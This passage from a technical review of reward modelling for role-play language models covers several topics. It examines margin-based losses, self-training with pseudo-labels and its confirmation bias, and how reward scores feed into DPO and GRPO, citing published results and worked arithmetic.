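Part of the drop may come from leaving out self-training, which the 2026 abstract does not mention. That can't be the whole reason, because the margin without self-training or the SFT term gained about 7.5 points in 2025. A stronger baseline or a different role-play test would explain the rest. The drop is even larger if 4.85% is a relative improvement rather than a difference in percentage points. From a baseline accuracy of 60%, it would be a gain of only 2.9 points.

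The annotators may have changed as well. *ChARM* describes its training pairs as labelled by experts, while the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) for the later paper says the team recruited annotators through crowdsourcing and mentions synthetic narrative data written with GPT-4o. If the later paper's labels were noisier, they would limit how often any reward model could agree with them and shrink the differences between losses.

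The gain on general tasks hardly changed between the two papers, but the gain on role-play fell by almost two thirds. An unusually weak role-play baseline in 2025 would explain this. The 2026 role-play gain is therefore the safer estimate of how much the margin helps on subjective text. It is still well above the half point that Touvron and colleagues gained from rating-based margins, though they had far more training data and a much larger model.

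## Self-training on unlabelled pairs to widen coverage

RoleplayPref, Fang and colleagues' collection of role-play dialogues, has 1,108 characters, but experts labelled fewer than 5,000 pairs for each of the two qualities that the reward models judge, an average of about four per character. Unlabelled replies cost much less because language models can write any number of them. Self-training uses the reward model's own confident judgements to label these replies for training.

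### How self-training works

A typical loop has five steps:

1. Train a seed reward model on the available human labels.
2. Score both responses in every unlabelled pair and treat the higher-scoring one as the chosen response.
3. Keep the pairs on which the model is confident, meaning that the reward gap is wide.
4. Train again on the human labels and these machine-made ones, which researchers call pseudo-labels.
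5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

Unlike labelling by people or a stronger model, self-training adds no outside knowledge or judgement, so its main attraction is its low price. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* that a label costs about 67 cents from a person, one cent from GPT-4o and a hundredth of a cent from the reward model itself.

A model can still learn something new from the pairs it labels confidently, because they contain more than the features that made it confident. Suppose the seed model has learned that good replies refer back to earlier parts of the conversation. It can then correctly label pairs with an unfamiliar character when only one reply refers back. If the better replies also use the character's turns of phrase, the next model can learn those and use them to judge pairs where neither reply refers back.

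Pseudo-labels have to be more definite than the model's own predictions to change the model. If training used the predicted probability q = σ(g) as a soft label, where g is the reward gap, the slope of the loss, σ(g) − q, would be zero. Most methods therefore use hard labels, which treat the predicted winner as certain, and discard doubtful pairs. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps a pair only if the predicted probability is at least 0.8, which in a Bradley-Terry model would be a reward gap of at least 1.39. The hard label treats a predicted 80% preference as unanimous, so training on it widens the gap further.

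### Confirmation bias

When a reward model is confident but wrong, self-training adds its incorrect label to the training set, and the next model learns the error more firmly. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels.

Pseudo-labels can do more harm than one would expect from their error rate. Suppose a developer has 4,800 human labels, 10% of them wrong, and adds 2,000 pseudo-labels, 25% of them wrong. The overall error rate rises only to about 14%. If the human errors are careless clicks, they don't favour any particular kind of reply and largely cancel out. But if the seed model made its 500 errors because it overrates long replies, training on them pushes the next model to overrate long replies too.

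*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias rises abruptly as true labels become scarce, and that pseudo-labels contain the most errors early in training. Both are problems for a role-play project with a few thousand labels and a seed model that is right only about 60% of the time on new characters.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on annotator disagreement, reward models were less confident on ties but not on pairs that divided annotators. A confidence threshold would therefore remove many ties but keep many divided pairs, which self-training would label as if everyone agreed. Human labels favouring the other response would narrow the reward gap, but an unlabelled pair has none, so the gap can keep widening in every round.

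### A loop for role-play

Fang and colleagues call their self-training method "self-evolution". They start with a pool of 20,000 unlabelled samples and a seed model trained with the act-adaptive margin. They score the quality of each pair as Q = G + M, where G is the reward gap and M is the act-adaptive margin, which measures how much more probable the chosen response is than the other under the language model. Two thresholds on Q divide the pool into three sets.

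| Set | Quality score | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Above the upper threshold | It joins the training set unchanged |
| Uncertain | Between the thresholds | It waits for the next round |
| Difficult | At or below the lower threshold | Its rejected response is made worse, then it joins the training set |

The loop repeats until few uncertain pairs are left or accuracy stops improving.

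Adding M to the gap probably counts the language model's preference twice. Training with the margin already adds M to the reward gap that minimizes the loss, so Q, the gap plus M, equals the log-odds of people's preference plus 2M. If readers are evenly divided over two replies and M is 2, the gap is 2 and Q is 4. That is about the same Q as for a pair with M = 0 on which 98% of readers agree. Subtracting M from the gap would give a better estimate of how much people agree.

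The difficult set needs rewriting because its pairs are the least reliable. Fang and colleagues use strong language models to make the rejected response less fluent and engaging, write a reply in the voice of a different character, or remove actions and expressions.

| Response | Content |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Doraemon agrees to lend the bread this once, warns Nobita not to eat too much and rummages helplessly in his gadget pouch |
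| Rejected | Doraemon refuses, scolds Nobita for never studying and stomps angrily |
| Rejected, less fluent and engaging | A flat refusal in one short sentence |
| Rejected, wrong character | The speaker says she is Nobita's friend Shizuka and has no memory bread |
| Rejected, actions removed | The same scolding refusal without the stomping |

### Which response counts as chosen?

The loop scores "chosen" and "rejected" responses in unlabelled data, but Fang and colleagues don't explain how responses are assigned to these roles. The assignment affects what the difficult set contains, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of Q.

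If the seed model assigns the roles by score, the gap G is never negative. A low Q then means that the model gives the replies similar scores, or that its likelihoods contradict its scores. If the roles follow the order in which the replies are stored, about half of the pairs are reversed. The clearest of these would have the lowest Q, and the loop would spoil the better reply when it only needed to swap the labels. If the roles come from outside information, such as which language model wrote each reply, the data already has weak labels and the loop partly trains the reward model to prefer one language model's writing.

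Rewriting has one advantage over ordinary pseudo-labels. The reply is made worse on purpose, so the label doesn't depend on the reward model's predictions and is less exposed to confirmation bias. This works only if the original reply is good enough to be the preferred one.

The drawback is that rewriting makes the pairs much easier to judge. Choosing between the original two Doraemon replies requires knowing that he usually grumbles and then gives in. After the rewriting, the reward model can choose just by detecting a wrong speaker name, a very short reply or a missing action in brackets. It may learn to reward stage directions whether or not they suit the character.

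Under the plain loss, such pairs soon have little influence on training. The act-adaptive margin can preserve their influence, because a reply from the wrong character is likely to have low probability in context. With M at 4, the gradient weight at a reward gap of 3 is still 0.73. Fang and colleagues report only the combined effect of the precise and rewritten pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether the rewritten ones teach fine distinctions.

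Spoiled examples can be useful training data in other settings. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) trains a reward model for images and text without human preference labels, by comparing web captions with altered captions for the same image. It also describes earlier work that trained a text reward model to prefer a web page's real continuation to those of other pages. The paper stresses that the choice of comparisons determines what a reward model learns. For role-play, that would favour changing one trait of a character while keeping length, fluency and formatting the same.

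### Results from 2,250 and 4,800 human labels

Fang and colleagues ran the loop from seed sets of two sizes. Each cell shows accuracy on new characters, with the number of training pairs in brackets.

| Round | Knowledge consistency | Character attractiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller seed set | 60.2% (2,250) | 57.4% (2,250) | 58.8% |
| 1 | 61.2% (3,176) | 58.6% (3,505) | 59.9% |
| 2 | 61.6% (3,722) | 60.8% (4,181) | 61.2% |
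| 3 | 61.4% (4,225) | 61.6% (4,627) | 61.5% |
| 4 | 62.8% (4,535) | 61.4% (4,904) | 62.1% |
| Larger seed set | 63.4% (4,800) | 59.2% (4,800) | 61.3% |
| 1 | 64.4% (6,375) | 61.4% (6,918) | 62.9% |
| 2 | 63.6% (7,084) | 62.6% (7,652) | 63.1% |
| 3 | 63.4% (7,738) | 61.0% (8,149) | 62.2% |
| 4 | 63.8% (8,030) | 58.8% (8,328) | 61.3% |

Starting from 2,250 human labels, four rounds of self-training raised average accuracy by 3.3 points, to 62.1%. By then the training sets had roughly doubled, to about the size of the larger seed set, and about half their labels were machine-made. A model trained on a similar number of labels, all from humans, scored 61.3%. Self-training therefore did about as well as doubling the human labels, which raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The 0.8-point difference is too small to show that either is better.

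From 4,800 labels, the average gained 1.8 points by the second round and lost them all by the fourth.

If the models from two rounds disagree on a fifth of the test pairs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gain from the smaller seed set is then 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, especially as the average rose in every round. The gain from the larger set is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

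The main comparison in *ChARM* slightly overstates the benefit of the larger seed set. It uses the best test score from any round for each quality, which favours lucky results, and the two scores come from different rounds. Accuracy on familiar characters hardly changed, and language models trained by DPO on the improved rewards scored only slightly higher. Wider coverage should produce a larger gain on new characters, but these differences are too small to confirm this.

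Attractiveness fell by 3.8 points between the second and fourth rounds and ended below the seed model. Fang and colleagues suggest that the cause was overfitting to noisy data, which would fit confirmation bias. However, those rounds added only 676 pairs, about 8% of the final training set, which seems too few to cause such a large drop alone. Differences between training runs may explain part of it, as may repeated training on the same pairs if each round continued from the previous model.

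### Larger experiments on general preferences

Self-training produced much larger gains for He and colleagues. Their model reads both responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each one separately as a Bradley-Terry model does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one sixteenth of the labels in a mixture of eight preference datasets, then self-trained it on the remaining pairs with their labels hidden.

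| Training data | Pairs | Share with pseudo-labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth of the human labels | 44,000 | 0% | 68.8% |
| Self-training, round 1 | 95,000 | 54% | 79.0% |
| Self-training, round 2 | 291,000 | 85% | 82.8% |
| Self-training, round 3 | 352,000 | 88% | 84.2% |
| One quarter of the human labels | 175,000 | 0% | 83.7% |
| All human labels | 700,000 | 0% | 86.2% |

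Three rounds of self-training helped about as much as using four times as many human labels. These gains are far too large to be sampling error on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. He et al. chose a small seed set because a model trained on a quarter of the labels was already close to its limit.

A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model also improved, from 52.4% to 62.5%, with almost all of the gain in the first two rounds. It became better calibrated too, because the seed model had been underconfident and training on hard labels widened the gaps between its scores. A seed model that is already overconfident could become less calibrated.

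The clearest sign of confirmation bias comes from PairRM, a small existing preference model that He and colleagues trained on its own labels, without any human labels. Its accuracy on Chat-Hard, where a superficially attractive answer is often wrong, fell from 53.3% to 38.4% in two rounds and recovered only to 43.0% in the third. Yet its safety accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. Self-training can therefore correct some of a model's errors, presumably where its confident judgements are better than its average ones, but an overall score can hide the categories where self-training reinforces errors.

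Huang and colleagues began with 15% of the human labels and trained with a hinge loss, so they also used a fixed margin. The table shows their results averaged over three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Seed model | After self-training | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Reddit summaries | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
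| UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4) | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Stack Overflow answers | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

The average gain was 7.9 points, and the self-trained models came within 0.3 points of models trained on all the labels. Some of the gain may come from extra training. The seed models scored only about 57% on the Anthropic data after training on roughly 11,500 pairs, which suggests they were undertrained. Training them for longer on the same human labels would have shown how much the pseudo-labels added.

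Self-training still benefited from more human labels. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Anthropic data, it reached 68.6% accuracy from 15% of the labels and 71.8% from 60%, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training on all of them. Replacing the 15% of human labels with labels from GPT-4o lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. It assumes that the seed model and its confident labels are each right more than half the time. These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion, because a model that is right on 70% of pairs could get worse by training on labels that are only 60% correct. In their experiments, the second round lowered accuracy for one model on UltraFeedback.

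Both studies made their unlabelled pairs by hiding the labels in existing preference datasets. These pools were unusually favourable because they closely resembled the labelled data, and annotators or GPT-4 had already found a winner in each pair. A fresh pool of role-play replies, like the one Fang and colleagues used, contains ties, pairs on which annotators disagree, and new characters. This may partly explain why their gains were smaller.

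### Self-training for individual tastes

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lets the same response receive different labels for different users. A bleak ending can become a positive example for one reader and a negative one for another, so self-training need not push everyone towards the majority's taste.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a single score threshold to label individual responses good or bad, but Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. The paper's theoretical justification assumes a model that already separates good from bad responses by a sufficient margin.

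Xu and colleagues penalise the square of each labelled pair's average score, which pulls the scores in both example pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. They then estimate how likely each user is to choose a response with a given score. They label the responses with confident estimates and ignore the others.

For users in the training data, training on unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. For new users, each with a small set of labelled pairs, the gain with the penalty was between zero and 0.6 points. These results come from two datasets, one with real users and one with simulated users, and are averages over five training runs. The gains are small partly because the scoring layer sits on top of a reward model that was already strong.

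The benefit also depends on which language models generated the unlabelled responses. In a test with simulated users and 20% of labels flipped, Xu and colleagues gradually replaced responses from familiar models with responses from unfamiliar ones.

| Share of the pool from unfamiliar models | Gain from self-training, in points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.21 |
| 25% | 3.07 |
| 50% | 2.14 |
| 75% | 1.22 |
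| 100% | 0.66 |

Self-training thus helped least where the new text differed most from the labelled data, which limits how far it can widen coverage.

### Other uses of unlabelled data

*GRAM-R²* (2025) applies self-training to reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. It claims to be the first use of self-training for reward models, although He and colleagues had published such a method a year earlier. Its predecessor, *GRAM* (2025), uses unlabelled data to pre-train a general reward model that developers can adapt to particular tasks.

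*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) needs no labelled seed set. Its method looks for labels that fit together well according to the language model itself. Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labelled this way beat models trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Human labels did better on difficult comparisons once there were enough of them. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, but a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. Close calls between two good role-play replies are probably more like these hard sets, so a limited budget for human labels should go to them.

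### Filters and stopping rules

The exact confidence threshold seems to matter less than expected. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable across the thresholds they tested on one dataset. Huang and colleagues got their most consistent improvements from the loosest of three settings. Their reward model gives each answer a probability of being good, and the first filter accepts a pair if one answer is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If these probabilities are sigmoids of Bradley-Terry scores, a pair can pass with only a 60% predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer.

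Huang and colleagues' later filter, meant to find harder pairs, requires the two probabilities to differ by 0.3, which corresponds to at least a 78% preference. It is therefore stricter about the gap, and it adds only pairs where both answers look good or both look bad. Accuracy rose again after they switched to this filter in the third round, so variety may matter more than extra confidence.

*LEASE* (2024), a method for reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour, requires low uncertainty as well as high confidence. One way to measure a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they agree. As with ensemble margins, this would not remove errors that all the models share.

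Recomputing the pseudo-labels in every round is safer than accumulating them, since early labels are the least accurate. He et al. and Xu et al. both recompute them, and both restart training from the initial weights each round so that the model doesn't see the same human labels for many epochs. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* recommends a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every batch. Without this minimum, pseudo-labels can outweigh the human labels, as they might have in He et al.'s third round, where they made up 88% of the data.

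Confidence is a poor guide to when to stop self-training, because self-training makes a model more confident whether or not it is becoming more accurate. In He and colleagues' experiment, the number of accepted pseudo-labels grew from 51,000 to 308,000 while the gain per round shrank from 10.2 points to 1.4. This is a problem for Huang and colleagues' rule, which is to stop when too few pairs pass the filter (about 600 on the Anthropic data), and for one of Fang and colleagues' stopping conditions, a shrinking uncertain set.

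Accuracy on held-out human labels is a better test if the pairs are separate from the final test set and include unfamiliar characters. The held-out set has to be fairly large: if successive models disagree on a fifth of pairs, measuring a change with a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,000 pairs, almost as many as in Fang and colleagues' smaller seed set. A developer who can't spare that many labels could decide in advance to run only one or two rounds, because most of the gains in these experiments came by then. For subjective text, collecting several votes on each held-out pair would also show whether the gaps are widening on pairs that divide readers, which accuracy alone can't detect.

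## How the rewards are used in direct preference optimisation

For role-play, Fang and colleagues used the reward model's scores mainly for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Standard DPO uses only which of two responses scored higher and ignores how far apart the scores were. This limits how much a margin in the reward model can improve the language model.

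### From the reinforcement-learning objective to the DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a language model π to earn high rewards without drifting too far from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the model they started from. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β sets the price of drifting. The model that maximises this has a known form:

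π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

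The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains for each response is the implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Let h be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then the Bradley-Terry loss with h in place of the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(h)

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The implicit gap h is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The next update pushes the two log-probabilities further apart, scaled by β and by a weight of σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so h is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

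### What the reward model contributes

DPO can learn directly from human labels. To use a reward model instead, developers typically follow four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Pick a chosen and a rejected response, often the highest-scored and the lowest-scored.
4. Train the language model on these pairs with the DPO loss.

The scores affect only the third step. The example below shows how three reward models might score the same four replies.

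| Reply | Plain loss | Same order, gaps three times as wide | Different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Training pair | A over D | A over D | B over D |

The first two reward models produce identical training data, so DPO trains the same language model from either. A margin in the reward model's loss therefore helps plain DPO only if it changes which replies score highest and lowest, or which pairs the developer keeps. A developer who discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 2 would keep the A–D pair under the second reward model and discard it under the first, but lowering the threshold to 0.67 for the first model would have the same effect.

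Plain DPO also discards the reward model's uncertainty. A reward gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of people would prefer the higher-scoring reply, but DPO trains on the pair with a single label, as if everyone agreed. A soft label of σ(g), where g is the reward gap, would keep this information, but if a margin in the reward model's loss had inflated g, the soft label would inflate DPO's implicit reward gap too.

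### Online methods and the size of a score

PPO and other online methods sample new responses from the language model as it trains, and they use the scores themselves. In PPO, a reward model with wider gaps weakens the penalty for drifting, as described earlier for Llama 2. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is less sensitive to overall scale. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

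advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a margin affects them only if it changes the shape of the score distribution, not just its scale. Llama 2's rating-based margins pushed the scores towards a distribution with two peaks, and the table shows how that could affect four responses.

| Response | Evenly spaced rewards | Advantage | Rewards in two humps | Advantage |
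|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.09 |
| Third | 2 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −0.91 |
| Second | 3 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.91 |
| Best | 4 | 1.34 | 6 | 1.09 |

The responses are in the same order in both cases, but the humps double the difference in advantage between the two middle responses. If readers are divided over those two, GRPO will push the language model hard towards one of them for little reason.

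Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three role-play replies scored 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50. The replies' advantages are −0.7, 1.41 and −0.7, so a difference of 0.01, which may be meaningless, has as much influence as a real difference in quality.

### ChARM's rewards in role-play training

Fang and colleagues tested their reward models by training two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on 6,864 dialogues from RoleplayPref, half Chinese and half English. The reward model scored the six replies to each dialogue. In describing the experiment, they don't explain how they picked two replies out of six, or how they combined the scores for knowledge consistency and character attractiveness.

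The team evaluated the results on two benchmarks. CharacterEval has 4,564 Chinese samples from dialogues with 77 characters and measures attractiveness, conversational ability and knowledge consistency. RoleplayEval, which they built, has 400 samples each in Chinese and English, and GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 5 against written criteria. The rows labelled "margin" also include the SFT term in the reward model's loss.

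| Rewards used for DPO | 7B, CharacterEval | 7B, RoleplayEval (Chinese / English) | 32B, CharacterEval | 32B, RoleplayEval (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.25 | 3.87 / 3.83 | 3.31 | 3.95 / 3.90 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 3.26 | 3.76 / 3.73 | 3.51 | 3.98 / 4.04 |
| Act-adaptive margin | 3.58 | 3.87 / 3.86 | 3.73 | 4.05 / 4.08 |
| Margin and self-training | 3.58 | 3.91 / 3.91 | 3.75 | 4.07 / 4.10 |

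On CharacterEval, Bradley-Terry rewards barely changed the 7B model's average, while rewards from the margin model raised it by 0.33. The 32B model gained 0.20 from Bradley-Terry rewards and another 0.22 from the margin. Self-training added nothing for the 7B model and 0.02 for the 32B model. Plain DPO uses only the ranking, so the margin must have changed which replies the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This is plausible because the act-adaptive margin adds the language model's own preference to the scores and had raised accuracy on role-play pairs by several points.

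With Bradley-Terry rewards, the 7B model's average stayed flat because its scores moved in opposite directions. Attractiveness rose from 3.14 to 3.22 and knowledge from 2.92 to 2.98, but conversational ability fell from 3.69 to 3.57. Fang and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect" and attribute it to weak reward signals. With the margin, conversational ability rose to 3.84. All three of the 32B model's scores rose even with Bradley-Terry rewards.

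GPT-4o's ratings suggest a much smaller benefit. Bradley-Terry rewards lowered the 7B model's rating, and the margin only brought it back to its starting level. For the 32B model, the margin added 0.07 in Chinese and 0.04 in English. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8, an average over 400 samples has a standard error of 0.04, so these gains could be due to chance. The seesaw also appears in the ratings of the full method, where the 7B model's empathy score in English fell from 3.90 to 3.65 and its knowledge score in Chinese fell from 3.59 to 3.54.

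The large CharacterEval gain may be partly due to which model's replies the reward model picked. One of the six models that wrote replies was ByteDance's role-play model, Doubao-Character. Doubao-Pro-Character, also from ByteDance, had the highest CharacterEval average of the existing models, scoring 3.62 for attractiveness, 3.81 for conversation and 3.36 for knowledge. After training with the full method, the 7B model scored 3.61, 3.79 and 3.35. If the margin led the reward model to pick Doubao's replies more often, DPO may have trained the 7B model to imitate them. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the two models' scores aren't similar on RoleplayEval and the 32B model scored 0.16 higher than Doubao on CharacterEval. Counting how often each reward model picked each writer's replies would test this explanation.

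Fang and colleagues also had five people compare the 32B model's replies with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Doubao-Pro-Character on 200 samples. The annotators favoured the 32B model over all three. This is good evidence that the method as a whole worked, but little evidence about the effect of the margin, because the annotators did not compare the 32B model with the one trained on Bradley-Terry rewards.

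The 2026 version of the work replaces DPO with GRPO as its main example. Fang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the CharacterEval and Charm benchmarks. A margin can help in more ways with GRPO, because the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order. But a high final score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the margin and how much from training online.

### Putting a margin inside the DPO loss

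Developers can also make DPO sensitive to preference strength by subtracting a margin m from the implicit gap:

loss = −log σ(h − m)

For a pair with an implicit gap of 0.5, the gradient weights, before multiplying by β, are:

| Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.92 |

The arithmetic of a margin is the same in DPO as in a reward model, but a reward model can meet the margin by scaling up its scoring layer, which does not change any ranking. DPO has no scoring layer, so the language model can widen the implicit gap only by changing the probabilities it assigns to text. At a β of 0.1, an implicit gap of 3 means the log-probabilities of the two responses have moved apart by 30. A margin therefore pushes the model further from its reference, and so does a smaller β, so a fair test of a margin has to tune β separately for each loss.

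Plain DPO already contains a margin of a kind. Its implicit gap can be written as

h = β [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − β [log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)]

The second term works as a margin on the first. It is β times the act-adaptive margin, computed from the frozen reference model. *AMaPO* criticises this built-in margin because it can be negative and doesn't change when the model starts or stops ranking a pair correctly.

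Other methods set the margin or weight explicitly. In the table, g is a separate reward model's gap.

| Method | Loss | Source of the margin or weight |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − γ) | A constant γ |
| ODPO | −log σ(h − α f(g)) | The reward gap, through an increasing function f |
| DPO-PoP | −log σ(h − h_weaker) | The implicit gap of a weaker preference |
| MADPO | −w(g) log σ(h) | A weight based on the reward gap |

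In SimPO (2024), s is β times the average log-probability per token. The method removes the reference model, corrects for length and adds a margin all at once, so its overall results don't isolate the margin's effect. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues object that a uniform margin doesn't account for how strong each preference is. They vary the margin from pair to pair by building a new reference distribution from the model being trained and the original reference.

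### Constant margins, score offsets and preferences over preferences

ODPO, or DPO with an offset, gives clear preferences larger margins. It applies a function f to the difference between the two responses' scores and multiplies the result by α, so the margin equals the score difference when α is 1 and f leaves the difference unchanged. Chittepu and colleagues tested this case alongside their own method, DPO-PoP, which needs no scores. In DPO-PoP, when an annotator judges one preference stronger than another, the implicit reward gap of the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one.

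Suppose the stronger preference has an implicit gap of 0.5 and the weaker one has a gap of 0.8. The margin is then 0.8, which raises the stronger pair's weight from 0.38 to σ(0.3) = 0.57. The weight falls below 0.5 once that pair's gap passes 0.8. DPO-PoP blocks the gradient through the margin because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also keeps margins between zero and a fixed maximum and computes them with a slowly updated copy of the model, since unlimited margins made training unstable. Training took 1.24 times as long as plain DPO for the same number of steps.

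They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by language models, and repeated every run with six random seeds. The win rate is the share of prompts on which UltraRM, a larger reward model, scored the tested model's response above plain DPO's. AlpacaEval 2 is an automated comparison of responses against those of a fixed baseline, adjusted here for response length.

| Loss | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
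|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, random pairing | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

A constant margin made little difference. Using the score difference as a margin raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, but UltraRM scored the resulting text higher 61% of the time. Using the same difference as a weight gave similar accuracy but improved the text much less. In reward models, by contrast, weights tend to do slightly better than margins. This difference fits the idea that a margin in DPO mainly affects how far the language model moves.

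UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, so it may favour models trained on UltraFeedback's score differences, but Chittepu and colleagues found the same ordering with an independent reward model. The score margin does less well on AlpacaEval 2, where its gain of 0.7 points is within the confidence intervals. DPO-PoP's gain of 2.5 points is clearer.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of randomly paired preferences from a set of 5,000. Its answers matched the order of the UltraFeedback scores 75% of the time. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, compared with 56.9% for the score margin and 53.1% for the constant margin. Overall RewardBench accuracy was about the same for every loss, between 73.1% and 73.8%. The score margin lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 62.8% to 61.3% but improved the generated text, so a developer who judged it only by accuracy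 would have rejected it.

Some of DPO-PoP's advantage may come from random pairing, which favours strong preferences, rather than from its margins. Testing a version with the same sampling but no margin would separate the two effects. The experiments used only judgements by language models, so they don't show whether people can reliably say which of two literary preferences is stronger.

### More weight for close pairs

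Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite view of which pairs need help. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model, then gives close pairs more weight and clear ones less. The weight is

w(g) = σ(c × g) / σ(g)

where c is above 1 when the size of the gap is below a threshold τ, and below 1 when it is above τ. Pairs that the reward model ranks against the label by τ or more keep a weight of 1, because the formula would otherwise give them enormous weights.

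The ratio is chosen so that, if people prefer the first of two responses with probability σ(g), the weighted labels add up to σ(c × g) for that response and σ(−c × g) for the other. The loss is then lowest when the implicit gap h equals c × g. For example, if the gap g is 0.5 and c = 2, DPO trains towards an implicit gap of 1.

The formula weakens clear preferences much less than Rho intends. Above the threshold, labels for the other response keep their full weight, so the loss is lowest at h = log[σ(c × g) / σ(−g)]. With g = 4 and c = 0.5, h is 3.9 rather than the intended c × g = 2. The reduction from g to h cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.7. Rho's ablation is consistent with this, as Rho attributes most of the improvement to the extra weight on close pairs.

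MADPO also has no finite target when the reward model supplies the labels, as it does in the role-play pipeline. The gap g is then always positive and the opposite label never appears, so DPO keeps widening the implicit gap. The weight only speeds this up or slows it down, by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The older IPO avoids the problem by replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared error. Rho describes IPO as pulling every pair towards an implicit gap of 1/2 from either side, so its target stays finite even when all the labels agree.

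Rho reports gains over the next-best method of up to 33.3% with high-quality data and 10.5% with low-quality data on a task of generating text with a given sentiment, based on IMDB film reviews. Sentiment is far easier to score consistently than the quality of fiction. For subjective text, strengthening close pairs is risky because readers often disagree on them. In the example above, a 62% preference is given a target suited to a 73% preference. Rho acknowledges that too strong a boost can make the model fit noise in difficult pairs.

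*AMaPO* bases its margin on whether the language model currently ranks the pair correctly, in order to shift the gradient towards misranked pairs. It standardises the margins, then applies an exponential. A margin raises the weight of correctly ranked pairs most, so keeping margins small on those pairs matters more than making them large on misranked ones.

### NVIDIA's matched comparison

Wang and colleagues ran the fairest test of margins and weights in DPO with human labels. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2-Preference with plain DPO, with DPO using the annotators' ratings of 1 to 3 as margins, and with DPO using the same ratings as weights. They also used their best reward model to train Llama online with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4-Turbo judged all three benchmarks.

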